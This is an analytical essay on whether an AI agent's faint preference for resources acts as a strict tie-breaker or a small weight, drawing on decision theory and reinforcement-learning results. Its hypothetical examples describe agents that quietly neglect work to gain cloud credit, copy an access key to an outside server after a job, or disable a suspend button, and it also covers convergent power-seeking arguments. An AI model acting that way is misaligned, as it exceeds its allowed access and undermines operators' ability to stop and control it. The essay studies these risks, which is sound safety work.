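# A faint preference for resources in an AI agent: tie-breaker or small weight?

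## What is a faint preference for resources, and what two forms can it take?

A faint preference for resources is a slight liking that an AI agent may have for holding money, computing power, access or influence, beyond what its main goal calls for. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an agent as an AI system that has goals in the outside world and does whatever it believes will best achieve them. The usual example is a language model inside a larger program. A person states an objective in ordinary English, the model works out a plan, and the program carries out the plan and adjusts it as results come in.

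Resources matter to AI safety because they are a form of power, and some well-known arguments for catastrophic risk involve agents that gather power at human expense. Most of those arguments concern agents that need resources for something else. Whether a faint preference for resources in themselves is less worrying depends on its form. It may be a tie-breaker, so the agent takes extra resources only when doing so doesn't set back its main goal. Or it may have a small weight, so the agent gives up a little of its main goal whenever the resources on offer are large enough. The two forms can look the same in everyday cases.

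A plan is a set of choices, one for every decision the agent might face. For each plan, M measures how well it serves the main goal, and R measures how much money, compute, access or influence it leaves the agent with. If a plan's outcome depends on chance, M and R are averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

M can represent several goals at once. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that agents have several goals and are not always willing to pursue one at the expense of the rest. Money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Values like these belong in M. R is cruder because it adds up things as different as dollars and influence, and it is best read as the agent's own tally. A neutral tally is probably impossible,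 because Tarsney proves that no measure of power that is useful for most final goals can rank every set of options.

Much of the formal work comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a program tries actions and gets a numerical reward at each step, set by a reward function. The agent's policy gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each one. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards, and training pushes the policy towards a high return. If the agent ends up wanting what the reward measured, its expected return can serve as M, but it may end up wanting something else.

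### Wanting resources for their own sake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". An agent seeks resources intrinsically if it would want them even if they helped with nothing else, and instrumentally if it wants them for what they can help it do.

An agent can seek resources without valuing them for their own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that very capable agents with almost any final goal would have reason to acquire resources, because matter, energy and computing power can serve nearly any purpose. For example, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use extra resources to keep checking the count. It could go on acquiring resources as long as it expected no other action to serve its goal better, even though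 it placed no value on the resources themselves. On Bostrom's account, an artificial mind could also lack every basic want that evolution gave to animals, so an agent's intelligence would not imply that it valued resources for their own sake.

The faint preference is intrinsic, and M and R distinguish it from an instrumental one. M already counts everything that resources do for the main goal. If an agent rents a second server because the first might crash, the extra safety raises M. If it keeps the second server after the job is over and expects no further use for it, that raises only R.

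A maze game illustrates the difference. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes that held keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only chests earned reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which uses its own version of the game, notes that keys have instrumental value but no intrinsic value under the true goal. The training mazes in the 2021 study had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a sound policy. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

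Those detours reduce the agent's return. At γ = 0.99, a chest that the agent opens on its tenth step adds 0.914 to the return, and one that it opens on its twentieth adds 0.826. Spending ten steps on a spare key therefore reduces the chest's value by nearly a tenth. The agent took these detours anyway, as if it had a more than faint preference for keys for their own sake.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts as turntrout, thinks that training might give agents an intrinsic preference for power on top of any instrumental one. The essayist gwern replied under Turner's post that the two looked like the same thing to him. He argued that an agent that keeps some savings or buys spare compute to be safe is acting like a sensible person who buys insurance, even if it can't say what the reserve is for. He added that every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and simply act, as a muscle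 does when it contracts on a signal, and that the action is still instrumental.

Sensible insurance raises M, so by definition the agent that gwern describes has no faint preference to explain. But as the reply suggests, someone who watches an agent buy spare compute cannot tell whether the motive is insurance or a faint preference without a good idea of how much spare compute the main goal justifies, and that is often hard to know. The motive is clear in cases like the surplus keys, where the extra resources plainly do nothing for the task.

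### The three decision rules

The standard theory of choice has no rule for breaking ties. Tarsney's agent follows the branch with the highest expected utility, and if several branches are equally good, it takes any one of them. An agent with a strict tie-breaker instead chooses the plan with the most R among those with the highest M. In symbols, it maximises R(p) over the plans p for which M(p) = max M.

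Economists call this a lexicographic preference, after the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters agree. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, contrast it with the assumption in most of economics that enough of one good will always persuade a person to give up a little of another. One of their examples is an investor who first minimises the chance of ruin, and compares expected wealth only among gambles where that chance is the same. This investor takes a 1 per cent risk of ruin over a 1.01 per cent risk, however much more the second gamble pays on average. In general, no single utility number can represent such a preference over gambles.

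Under the near-tie rule, the agent keeps every plan whose M is within a tolerance τ of the best, then takes the one with the most R. In symbols, it maximises R(p) over the plans with M(p) ≥ max M − τ. Setting τ to zero gives back the strict tie-breaker. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines this rule for whole policies, and its learning algorithms apply the same test action by action. There the ranking is built in on purpose, for instance to put safety ahead of performance, whereas a faint preference for resources would have the same structure without anyone intending it.

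The tolerance is measured from the best plan available. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this "absolute slacking" and distinguishes it from "absolute thresholding", where any action above some fixed value is acceptable. Suppose the best plan scores 100 and the agent accepts anything from 99 up. If a plan scoring 120 becomes available, an agent with a fixed threshold of 99 still accepts the old plans, while an agent with a tolerance of 1 accepts only plans scoring at least 119.

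An agent with a weighted preference scores every plan p at M(p) + wR(p) and picks the plan with the highest score. The weight w is the amount of M the agent will give up for one unit of R, and as long as w is above zero, enough R outweighs any finite loss of M. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a goal of this form for the maze game, with 1 − η points for each key and η points for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. Dividing by η doesn't change the agent's choices, and it leaves one point per chest and (1 − η)/η per key. At η = 0.99, the weight on a key is about 0.01, so it takes 99 keys to make up for one chest.

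So the three rules have two structures. The strict tie-breaker and the near-tie rule both use M to narrow the set of plans, then use R to choose among those left. The weighted preference combines M and R in a single sum.

### Four plans

Suppose a company asks an agent to clean up a database. M is the quality of the finished work, out of 100, and R is the cloud credit, in dollars, that the agent controls afterwards. Plan A does the job perfectly and leaves the agent with no credit. Plan B does it equally well and leaves the agent with $5. Plan C skimps very slightly on the checking and saves $50. Plan D neglects a small part of the job and uses the time to get $10,000. The last two columns give the score M + wR for two values of the weight w.

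| Plan | M | R | Score at w = 0.001 | Score at w = 0.00001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 5 | 100.005 | 100.00005 |
| C | 99.9 | 50 | 99.95 | 99.9005 |
| D | 99 | 10,000 | 109 | 99.1 |

An agent with a strict tie-breaker picks B, because only A and B reach 100 and B has more credit. The 10,000 dollars in plan D don't affect the choice, because D doesn't reach 100.

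With τ = 0.2, an agent that follows the near-tie rule keeps the three plans that score at least 99.8 and picks C, which has the most credit of the three. With τ = 1, it keeps all four plans and picks D. Its choice changes at τ = 0.1 and τ = 1 because C and D score 0.1 and 1 below the best plan. When τ is below 0.1, the agent behaves like a strict tie-breaker and picks B.

The weighted agent picks D at w = 0.001, because at that weight 10,000 dollars are worth 10 points of M and D loses only one point. At w = 0.00001, the same money is worth a tenth of a point, so the agent picks B. The agent switches at a weight of almost exactly 0.0001.

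This agent doesn't pick plan C at any weight. C beats B only if the weight is above roughly 0.002, and at that weight D scores far higher than both. Compared with B, C brings in 450 extra dollars per point of M lost and D brings in nearly 10,000, so an agent that trades M for money at a constant rate has no reason to stop at C. The near-tie agent picks C because τ = 0.2 rules out D, however much money D brings in.

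### What "faint" means in each case

All of these agents have a preference for resources that could fairly be called faint, but in a different sense for each rule. Under the strict tie-breaker, the preference is faint because it ranks last. The agent uses R only to choose among options that tie on M, so the preference has no adjustable strength, and counting the credit in cents instead of dollars changes nothing. Under the near-tie rule, the preference is faint because it applies only within the tolerance. There the agent chooses by R alone, so the agent that picks D at τ = 1 would give up a full point of M for a single extra dollar if no option within the tolerance offered more money.

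For the weighted preference, faint means that the agent gives each unit of a resource a small weight. Small weights can still add up to a large total, which is how an agent that values a dollar at a thousandth of a point ends up with $10,000. The weight also means little without its units, because w = 0.001 for each dollar and w = 0.00001 for each cent describe the same agent.

These two meanings are easy to confuse. Thorstad describes a system that places slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea, a misalignment he considers too mild to suggest disempowerment. He thinks that would take something much stronger, such as "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so much that feasible amounts of it could outweigh the disvalue of human disempowerment. If the preference for tea only breaks ties, he is clearly right to distinguish the two cases. But if it is a small weight,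 they could be the same agent in different surroundings, because a small weight outweighs everything else once the feasible amount is large enough. Whether that happens depends on the size of the weight, how much the agent can get, and how much disvalue it assigns to disempowerment.

Does training produce agents whose preference for resources only breaks ties, agents that accept small losses within a tolerance to gain resources, or agents that give resources a small weight against their other goals? And how much power-seeking does each kind of agent do, especially as agents grow more capable and plans like D become feasible?

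## Is a very small weight the same thing as a tie-breaker?

In the database example, the agent with a strict tie-breaker and the agent with a weight of 0.00001 both picked plan B. When an agent picks from a finite list of plans, there is always a positive weight small enough to match the tie-breaker. Often no positive weight does if the agent can adjust a plan by tiny amounts, so the difference between the two forms is not only theoretical.

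### A finite list of plans

Let δ be the difference in M between the best plan and the next best plan that is not tied with it. Let K be the difference between the highest and lowest R on the list. Then a weighted agent with any positive w below δ/K picks exactly what the strict tie-breaker picks.

The proof takes two lines. Let p be the tie-breaker's pick and q any other plan.

- If q ties with p on M, then q has no more R than p, so its score M + wR is no higher.
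- If q does not tie with p, it has at least δ less M, and its extra R is worth at most wK, which is less than δ, so its score is lower.

In the database example, the gap δ is 0.1 because plan C scores 99.9, and K is 10,000 dollars, so δ/K is 0.00001. The weighted agent switches from B to D at a weight of about 0.0001, ten times higher. The formula is conservative because it combines the smallest loss of M, from plan C, with the largest gain in R, from plan D, and no plan offers both.

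The threshold depends on the list of plans as well as on the agent. Suppose someone adds a plan E that scores 99.99 and brings in $1 million. Now δ/K is 0.00000001, and the agent with w = 0.00001 picks E, which totals 109.99 against B's 100.00005. The strict tie-breaker still picks B. So a negligible weight may stop being negligible when the options change, which matters a great deal if an agent's reachable resources grow.

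No finite record of an agent's choices can rule out a small weight. Suppose an agent has made a thousand choices from finite lists, and every one fits a strict tie-breaker. Each list has its own δ/K, and an agent with a positive weight below the smallest of them would have made the same choices. A long record that includes large temptations can still show that any weight must be very small. Knowingly picking D over B even once would show that the agent does not have a strict tie-breaker.

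### Decisions in sequence

An agent that acts over many steps chooses a whole policy, and the number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of situations. With 20 situations and two actions in each, there are more than a million policies that fix one action per situation. Finding the gap between the best policy and the next best would be tedious, so it is easier to compare actions.

Wu, Kang and Yin (*IncentRL*, 2026) derived bounds of this kind for a different purpose. They subtract a small penalty from an agent's reward when the outcomes linked to an action differ from the ones a designer prefers, and they bound how far the penalty can pull the agent away from its original task. Their proofs, which they call standard, apply to any penalty with a fixed maximum and, with the sign reversed, to a resource bonus.

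Suppose the agent gets a resource bonus between 0 and ρ at each step and gives it weight w. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so the bonuses, before weighting, add up to at most ρ + γρ + γ²ρ + … = ρ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 100ρ.

This limits how much of the main goal the agent can give up. The weighted agent's policy must score at least as well on M + wR as the policy that is best for M alone. The extra resources must therefore make up for any loss of M, and they are worth at most wρ/(1 − γ), so the loss can't be larger than that. With γ = 0.99, ρ = 1 and w = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.1.

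The agent loses nothing at all if, in addition, one action is strictly best for M in every situation and w is small enough. The action gap is the smallest amount by which the best action beats the runner-up in any situation, counting all later consequences. The bonus raises the value of every action by between 0 and wρ/(1 − γ), so a runner-up can gain at most that much on the best action. If wρ/(1 − γ) is less than the action gap, the best action stays best in every situation, so the agent keeps its original policy. With an action gap of 1 and γ = 0.99, w must be below 0.01 when ρ = 1, and below 0.00001 when ρ = 1,000.

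This is the same δ/K threshold, with the action gap as δ and ρ/(1 − γ) as K. Decisions far in the future don't lower it, because discounting shrinks the loss from a worse action and the bonus for choosing it by the same factor.

As Wu and colleagues point out, the bound can be loose, especially when γ is close to 1, because it allows for the worst case, where the best action brings no resources and the runner-up brings the full ρ at every step forever. If the runner-up brings ρ only once, w only has to be below the action gap divided by ρ, a limit that is a hundred times higher than the bound at γ = 0.99. The worst case can happen, though. In a one-step example in the same paper, the agent switches exactly at the threshold.

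A bigger limitation is that the bounds assume the agent has found the best policy for its combined score. If its policy scores up to ε below the best, the bound on the loss of M also rises by ε. When w is tiny, ε is probably often larger than wρ/(1 − γ) for real trained agents, in which case ordinary mistakes would hide the effect of the weight.

So far every situation has had a single best action, so a strict tie-breaker has had no effect. When there are ties, any positive weight breaks them. In an example from Wu and colleagues, two actions earn the same reward but carry different penalties, and the one with the larger penalty scores lower at every positive weight. With many situations, the weighted agent might break some ties correctly and still give up M elsewhere, so showing that it can match the tie-breaker in every situation takes one more step.

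Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) supply that step in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They proved that when there are finitely many situations and actions, and later rewards count for less, an agent with lexicographic goals always has a best policy that fixes one action for each situation. An agent with an ordinary single reward has one too. There are finitely many such policies, so the two-line proof applies to them, and some positive weight gives the same answer as the strict tie-breaker.

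If the agent may also act at random, there may be no gap, because it could take a slightly worse action with a probability of one in a million, or less, and come arbitrarily close to the best M. Another result from Wu and colleagues covers this case. They let the weight on the penalty grow without limit, which here is equivalent to letting the weight on resources, w, shrink to zero. As w shrinks, any policy that the weighted agent's choices approach achieves the best M, and has the most R of all the policies that do. In this sense, the strict tie-breaker is the limit of weighted agents as their weights shrink to zero.

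### Choices the agent can adjust by tiny amounts

There may be no weighted agent that reaches the limit. Suppose an agent decides how much computing time to request, and x is the amount beyond what the job needs. Let R = x and M = −x², so a small surplus does little harm and a large one does a lot.

The strict tie-breaker picks x = 0, the only plan with the highest M. The weighted agent maximises −x² + wx, whose slope, w − 2x, is zero at x = w/2. So it requests w/2 more units of R than the tie-breaker and loses w²/4 of M. At w = 0.01, it requests 0.005 extra units of R and loses 0.000025 of M.

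However small w is, the agent's choice differs from the tie-breaker's. Plans close to x = 0 score almost as well as x = 0 itself, so there is no gap and δ/K is zero. Because the curve is flat at the top, the agent's gain in R is first-order in w, while its loss of M is second-order. When w falls by a factor of ten, the extra R falls by a factor of ten and the loss of M by a factor of a hundred.

The result depends on the shape of the curve near its top. The table gives the x that the weighted agent picks for three versions of M, with R = x in each.

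| Weight w | M = −\|x\| | M = −x² | M = −x⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.063 |

If M = −|x|, the curve has a sharp peak, and each unit of R lowers M by a full point from the start, so the agent takes nothing extra as long as w is below 1. If M = −x⁴, the top is much flatter than with −x², and cutting the weight a hundredfold reduces the extra resources by less than a factor of five. When M changes little over a wide range, even a tiny weight can greatly affect how much the agent takes.

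*Penalty-based Methods for Simple Bilevel Optimization under Hölderian Error Bounds* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves general versions of the first two columns for convex optimisation, where there are no separate local peaks for a search to get stuck on. If M falls at least in proportion to the distance from its best plans, as −|x| does, there is a positive weight below which the two agents choose exactly the same plans. This threshold is the rate at which M falls divided by the rate at which R can rise. If M falls with the square of the distance, the paper guarantees only that the tie-breaker's choice comes close to the best combined score. For M = −x², its formula gives a shortfall of w²/4, which is exact.

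A continuous choice can therefore still have a safe weight. Suppose an agent divides its working hours between the main job and earning credit, and each hour it takes from the job costs 2 points of M and earns $100. If w is below 0.02, it spends every hour on the job, whether it has 8 hours or 8,000, because the loss in M and the credit earned both grow in proportion to the hours taken.

Problems where every cost, benefit and limit is proportional in this way are called linear programs. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) proves that, for any given linear program, one weight gives the strict-priority answer whatever the constants in the constraints are, such as the number of hours available. In earlier versions of the result, the weight depended on those constants. So a larger supply of resources doesn't always require a smaller weight. It makes no difference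 here because the terms of exchange stay the same, but a new plan that earned $10,000 an hour would lower the threshold from 0.02 to 0.0002.

It is hard to say in general how often main goals come to a point. Samadi, Burbano and Yousefian (2025), in *On iteratively regularized first-order methods for simple bilevel optimization*, note that linear programs come to a point under some conditions. They also show that least squares and logistic regression, two common ways of fitting a model to data, have the flatter, squared shape under certain conditions.

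Their paper is about how to compute the tie-breaker's answer, for instance to choose among many models that fit the data equally well. One method, which goes back to Tikhonov, gives the secondary objective a small weight and keeps lowering it during the calculation. Chen and colleagues explain that the weight has to go to zero, but slowly enough that the weights of all the steps add up to infinity. Lowering the weight would be unnecessary if a fixed small weight were always as good as strict priority.

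An agent's work usually includes both kinds of choice. Whether to ask for permission is a yes-or-no choice, and one answer may have a clearly higher M than the other. How much memory to reserve, or how long to keep a server running, is nearly continuous. An agent with a very small weight could act just like a strict tie-breaker in the yes-or-no choices and still ask for slightly too much whenever it chooses an amount. If it makes 1,000 separate choices like the one with M = −x², at w = 0.01, it gains 5 extra units of R and loses 0.025 of M in total.

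### Strict priority and utility theory

No fixed weight works for M = −x². The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that when M and R are both continuous quantities, no formula of any kind can combine them into a single score that gives M strict priority over R.

If M and R can each be any number from 0 to 1, no score U can be higher whenever a strict tie-breaker prefers a plan. Suppose there were such a score. At each level of M, the plan with R = 1 would score higher than the plan with R = 0, so there would be an interval between their two scores. The intervals for different levels of M would not overlap, because any plan with more M beats any plan with less. Each interval would contain at least one fraction, so every level of M would have a fraction to itself. That is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

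This difficulty does not arise on a finite list, where M + wR with w below δ/K is a good score. The two forms of preference can therefore be identical in the database example, even though they differ in principle.

Gambles make it easier to see which assumption of ordinary utility theory strict priority violates. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent maximises the expected value of a single utility number if its preferences satisfy four axioms, which Shakerinava and colleagues set out:

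- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, it likes p at least as much as r.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into both options, with the same probability, doesn't change which one it prefers.
- Continuity: if q ranks between p and r, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between q and a gamble that gives p with that probability and r otherwise.

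An agent with a strict tie-breaker violates only the continuity axiom. In the database example, it prefers B to A because B has $5 more credit, and A to D because D scores a point less. Suppose it can choose between A for certain and a gamble that gives B with some probability and D otherwise. The agent takes A if there is any chance of D, because the gamble's average M is then below 100. With no chance of D, the gamble is just B, and the agent takes it. So no probability makes the agent indifferent between A and the gamble, though continuity requires one.

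The agent with w = 0.00001 prefers B to A by 0.00005 on its combined score, and A to D by 0.9. It is therefore indifferent between A and a gamble on B or D when the chance of D is about 1 in 18,000. If the chance is lower, it will risk a botched job for $5 of credit, which the strict tie-breaker would never do.

This doesn't make the strict tie-breaker irrational. In their 1989 overview, Blume and colleagues report the view that economists may have assumed continuity more because it is mathematically convenient than because it describes behaviour accurately. Continuity is also hard to test, since someone who rejects a one-in-a-million chance of D might still accept a one-in-a-billion chance.

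According to Hausner's 1954 theorem, as Shakerinava and colleagues restate it, an agent that satisfies the other three axioms but not necessarily continuity still maximises expected utility. Its utility, however, is a list of numbers, which it compares in order. For the strict tie-breaker, the list is the average M followed by the average R. Other preferences may need a longer list, but according to Blume and colleagues, the list never needs more than n − 1 numbers when there are n possible outcomes.

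Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gave a simpler derivation. Fishburn sorted the differences between gambles into classes, which produce the order of priority. Here, differences in M would form the higher class, and differences in R alone would form the lower one. Chipman's *The Foundations of Utility* (1960) had already shown that ordered lists can represent any transitive ranking of any set of options, so a single utility number is a special case.

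Hausner's theorem also explains why a strict tie-breaker has no strength to measure. The agent's choices determine the second number except for its scale and any added multiple of the first. Replacing R with R + 5M leaves every choice the same, because 5M is equal for any two plans that tie on M. With a weighted preference, the same replacement changes M + wR to M + w(R + 5M), which reduces the effective weight on R from w to w/(1 + 5w).

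In one sense, a strict tie-breaker does have a weight, but the weight is infinitesimal, meaning that it is positive but smaller than every positive real number. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, use infinitesimals to represent preferences like those of a gambler who thinks a die is infinitely less likely to land on an edge than on a face. One bet pays v dollars if the die shows a one. The other pays 1 dollar if it shows a two or lands on any edge. The gambler takes the first bet if v is even slightly more than 1, and the second if v is 1 or less, so no value of v makes the bets equally good. Rizza likewise describes utility functions for lexicographic orderings, with values in number systems larger than the reals.

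In those terms, a strict tie-breaker is a weighted preference with an infinitesimal w. A programmer can't generally get the same effect with a very small ordinary number. For smooth choices, any such number is too large, and on a computer it can also be too small. In single-precision arithmetic, a common format with about seven significant digits, 100 and 100.000001 are the same number. If an agent computes M + wR in that format and w is too small, rounding removes the wR term and the agent doesn't break ties by R. To get strict priority reliably, the program has to compare plans on M first and only then on R, as the learning algorithms of Skalse and colleagues do.

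## Does a strict tie-breaker ever get to act?

A program that compares plans first on M considers R only when two plans have exactly the same M. For many goals that almost never happens, which supports the common argument that a strict tie-breaker for resources is harmless because it never affects what the agent does. The argument fails for other goals, including some that designers might choose because they look safe.

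### Why exact ties should be rare

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) contains a short proof that ties are rare in a precise sense. A policy can be described by the time the agent expects to spend in each state, with later visits counting for less. Its expected return is the reward in each state multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all states. A policy that spends 3, 1 and 0 units of time in three states ties with one that spends 2, 0 and 2 only if the rewards satisfy r₁ + r₂ = 2r₃.

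The rewards that satisfy this equation form a plane in three-dimensional space. Three rewards drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of falling on that plane. A finite set of policies gives a finite number of planes, so the probability of any tie for first place is also zero. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to whole decision problems and mentions an exception, in which the reward is the same everywhere and every policy is therefore optimal.

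That exception matters more than it seems to, because the proof gives each state its own reward. If a reward depends only on whether a database is clean, two states that differ only in whether the agent holds $5 or nothing will tie every time such a reward is drawn at random.

A better argument relies on uncertainty. M is an average over possible outcomes, and almost anything an agent does shifts some probability slightly. In the database example, plans A and B tied on M. But earning the extra $5 in plan B might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of delaying the clean-up. B then scores slightly lower than A on M, so an agent with a strict tie-breaker picks A. Or the $5 might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of paying for a repair, in which case the agent picks B because the repair would help the database. Its preference for R has no effect in either case.

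Academian (2010), in the LessWrong essay *VNM expected utility theory*, argued that lexicographic preferences can be rational but seldom lead to different choices from ordinary ones. Some commenters went further. Liron described an AI that infinitely prefers A to B and has a wrapped box containing B. It wouldn't put any effort into opening the box, because it would do better to flap its arms in case the butterfly effect raised the chance of A by one in a googol (a 1 followed by 100 zeros). Matt_Simpson concluded that secondary preferences "may as well not exist", and Douglas_Knight added that an agent can usually measure its first goal more closely instead of turning to the second.

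Comparing plans on R also takes computing time. Suppose that time is worth a millionth of a point of M. An agent with strict priority should then skip the comparison, by its own ranking. If it could rewrite its own program, it should remove R from its ranking. A weighted agent with w = 0.001 per dollar would still make the comparison as long as doing so brought in more than a tenth of a cent on average.

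This second argument has a gap. Rewriting a program also takes time and might introduce a bug, and both are bad for M. If the agent has time to spare and can do nothing more for M, comparing plans on R takes nothing away from M. The agent then has no reason to delete the preference, and R itself gives it a reason to keep it.

### Replies to the argument

One of Academian's replies was that a mind may not be able to represent a probability as small as one in a googol. It would then have to treat the probability as zero, and would open the box. CronoDAS, another commenter, compared this to coffee cooling in a room. In theory the coffee never quite reaches room temperature, but eventually the difference is smaller than the random fluctuations in the thermometer. If estimates of M are similarly noisy, an agent may be unable to tell which of two plans is better, and it can then use the tie-breaker.

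Academian liked this idea but pointed out that if more thinking could reduce the noise, an agent with strict priority ought to keep thinking. The noise therefore has to be something the agent knows it can't remove. The most plausible case in *VNM expected utility theory* is a fixed deadline. Someone bidding in the last seconds of two simultaneous auctions for socks may not have time to work out which colour is better for their chances of immortality, and can reasonably choose the colour they like. Liron disagreed, arguing that the lower goal becomes irrelevant no matter how precise the algorithm is.

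In both replies, the agent treats small differences in M as zero. An agent with this near-tie rule behaves quite differently from one with a strict tie-breaker.

Moral philosophers have a similar problem. Some hold that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one innocent death. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, asks what this view implies when the death is only a risk. Giving death infinite disvalue doesn't help, because it makes very different risks equally bad. Suppose a doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three medicines, which cause a fatal reaction with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Each has an expected value of minus infinity, so they rank equally, although the third is obviously best. An AI agent whose main goal was coded this way, with R as a tie-breaker, would choose the medicine by R.

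Comparing lists of numbers in order, as in Hausner's theorem, avoids that mistake. But then any risk of death, however small, outweighs any number of headaches, just as arm-flapping outweighs the box. Smith's solution, which builds on work by Chad Lee-Stronach, lets the decision-maker ignore sufficiently small risks. He measures their size by how abnormal the outcome would be, instead of how improbable.

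In a LessWrong reply that keeps strict priority, Academian imagined an AI that cares first about the brightness of a light and second about how red it is. If the AI knows it can't make the light any brighter, it will adjust the colour. Whether a strict tie-breaker ever acts therefore depends on which goals leave an agent in that position.

### Goals with ties built in

Even with pass/fail rewards, a strict tie-breaker would rarely get to act. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 if its program passes every test and 0 if not. Many different programs would pass and earn the same reward, but the agent has to choose before it knows the result. M is therefore the probability of passing, which can nearly always go up a little.

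*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates this with the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, whose task is to fill a cauldron. Like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, a broom that is 99.9 per cent sure of success will go on fetching water in case the cauldron leaks, so a strict tie-breaker would add nothing.

Exact ties are possible even when success is uncertain. Shakerinava and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves through coloured states for four steps and puts safety ahead of reward. Moving on from a green, red or blue state carries a 10 per cent risk of harm. Starting from green, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because the left route is safer. Starting from red, both routes are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward. The tie exists because the designers set each risk at exactly 10 per cent.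 Exact settings like this are common in games and simulations, but an agent that estimates risks from experience would rarely get exactly the same estimate for two different plans.

When M saturates, it matters whether M reaches its ceiling or only approaches it. Let x be the amount of some resource that the agent acquires. If M equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, all plans with x above 1 tie, and a strict tie-breaker makes the agent take as much as it can get. If M = 1 − e⁻ˣ, plans with different x never tie. Even at x = 50, one more unit adds about 10⁻²² to M, so the agent takes it to increase M, without any tie-breaker.

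Both cases change if acquiring each unit lowers M by even a billionth of a point. The first agent then stops at x = 1 and the second at about x = 20.7, and the tie-breaker makes no difference to either.

Computers also create ties by rounding. 1 − e⁻ˣ is stored as exactly 1 once x is above about 17.3 in single precision, or about 37.4 in double precision. Liron's AI would have the same problem. Single precision can't represent one in a googol at all. Double precision can, but it keeps only about 16 significant digits, so adding one in a googol to a probability of 0.5 still gives 0.5. An agent that gave its plans whole-number scores out of ten would have ties very often. These ties again come from treating small differences as zero, and the agent could remove many of them by calculating more carefully.

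A main goal that ends with the episode can produce ties that no amount of calculation would remove. Suppose M counts only what happens in the first 100 steps, and the agent finishes its job at step 90. In the remaining steps it could copy an access key to an outside server. If copying the key can't affect the finished job or its grade, M is the same either way. The tie-breaker then acts if R covers what the agent holds after step 100. If R also stops at step 100, a key that is useful only later adds nothing to R.

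In the theory in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, M can't stop while R continues. Shakerinava and colleagues assume that past events don't change how an agent ranks future ones, except that after a "terminal" event it is indifferent between all futures. Their formula for the value of an event e followed by a sequence of events τ is u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ). Here u and r are lists of numbers, such as M followed by R, and Γ(e) is a matrix that determines how much the future counts. For a terminal event, every entry of Γ(e) is zero, so M and R end together.

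An agent whose R continues after its M ends violates that assumption. Before the episode ends, it prefers one point of M to any number of dollars, and afterwards it ranks futures by dollars alone. Such an agent is possible, but it has to keep track of whether the episode is over.

Designers may also create ties on purpose. Soares discusses an objective that gives an agent the same expected score whether or not its operators press a suspend button, so that it has no incentive to interfere with the button. Even without a preference for resources, the agent will approve an update that deletes the button's code, because it calculates as if the button didn't exist. A strict tie-breaker would probably make things worse. A suspended agent usually can't acquire or use resources, so disabling the button would rank higher under R and no lower under M.

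### When the main goal itself takes the resources

Two formal models show what can happen to parts of the world that an agent's goal doesn't mention. In both, most of the pressure comes from M, so neither model is evidence about tie-breakers.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the regions' scores, and the agent is indifferent to a region whose score is the same whatever happens. Resources determine which actions the agent can take. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns everything it borrows and yields something new, like building solar panels that return the energy used to make them.

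Their first theorem is about a tie. Suppose the agent has a best plan that leaves alone a region it is indifferent to, and a cheap lunch there uses only resources the plan doesn't need. Adding the cheap lunch changes nothing in the regions the agent cares about, so the new plan is equally good. At least one best plan therefore takes resources from that region. The theorem doesn't determine which best plan the agent follows, but an agent with a strict tie-breaker for resources would follow one that takes them.

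The second theorem needs no tie-breaker. If resources from the region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources, every best plan takes something from the region. A third theorem extends this to an agent that cares slightly about the region. If events there can change its score by at most Δu, it still takes resources whenever they are worth more than Δu elsewhere. The authors think such an agent would find the Earth worth stripping for resources, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

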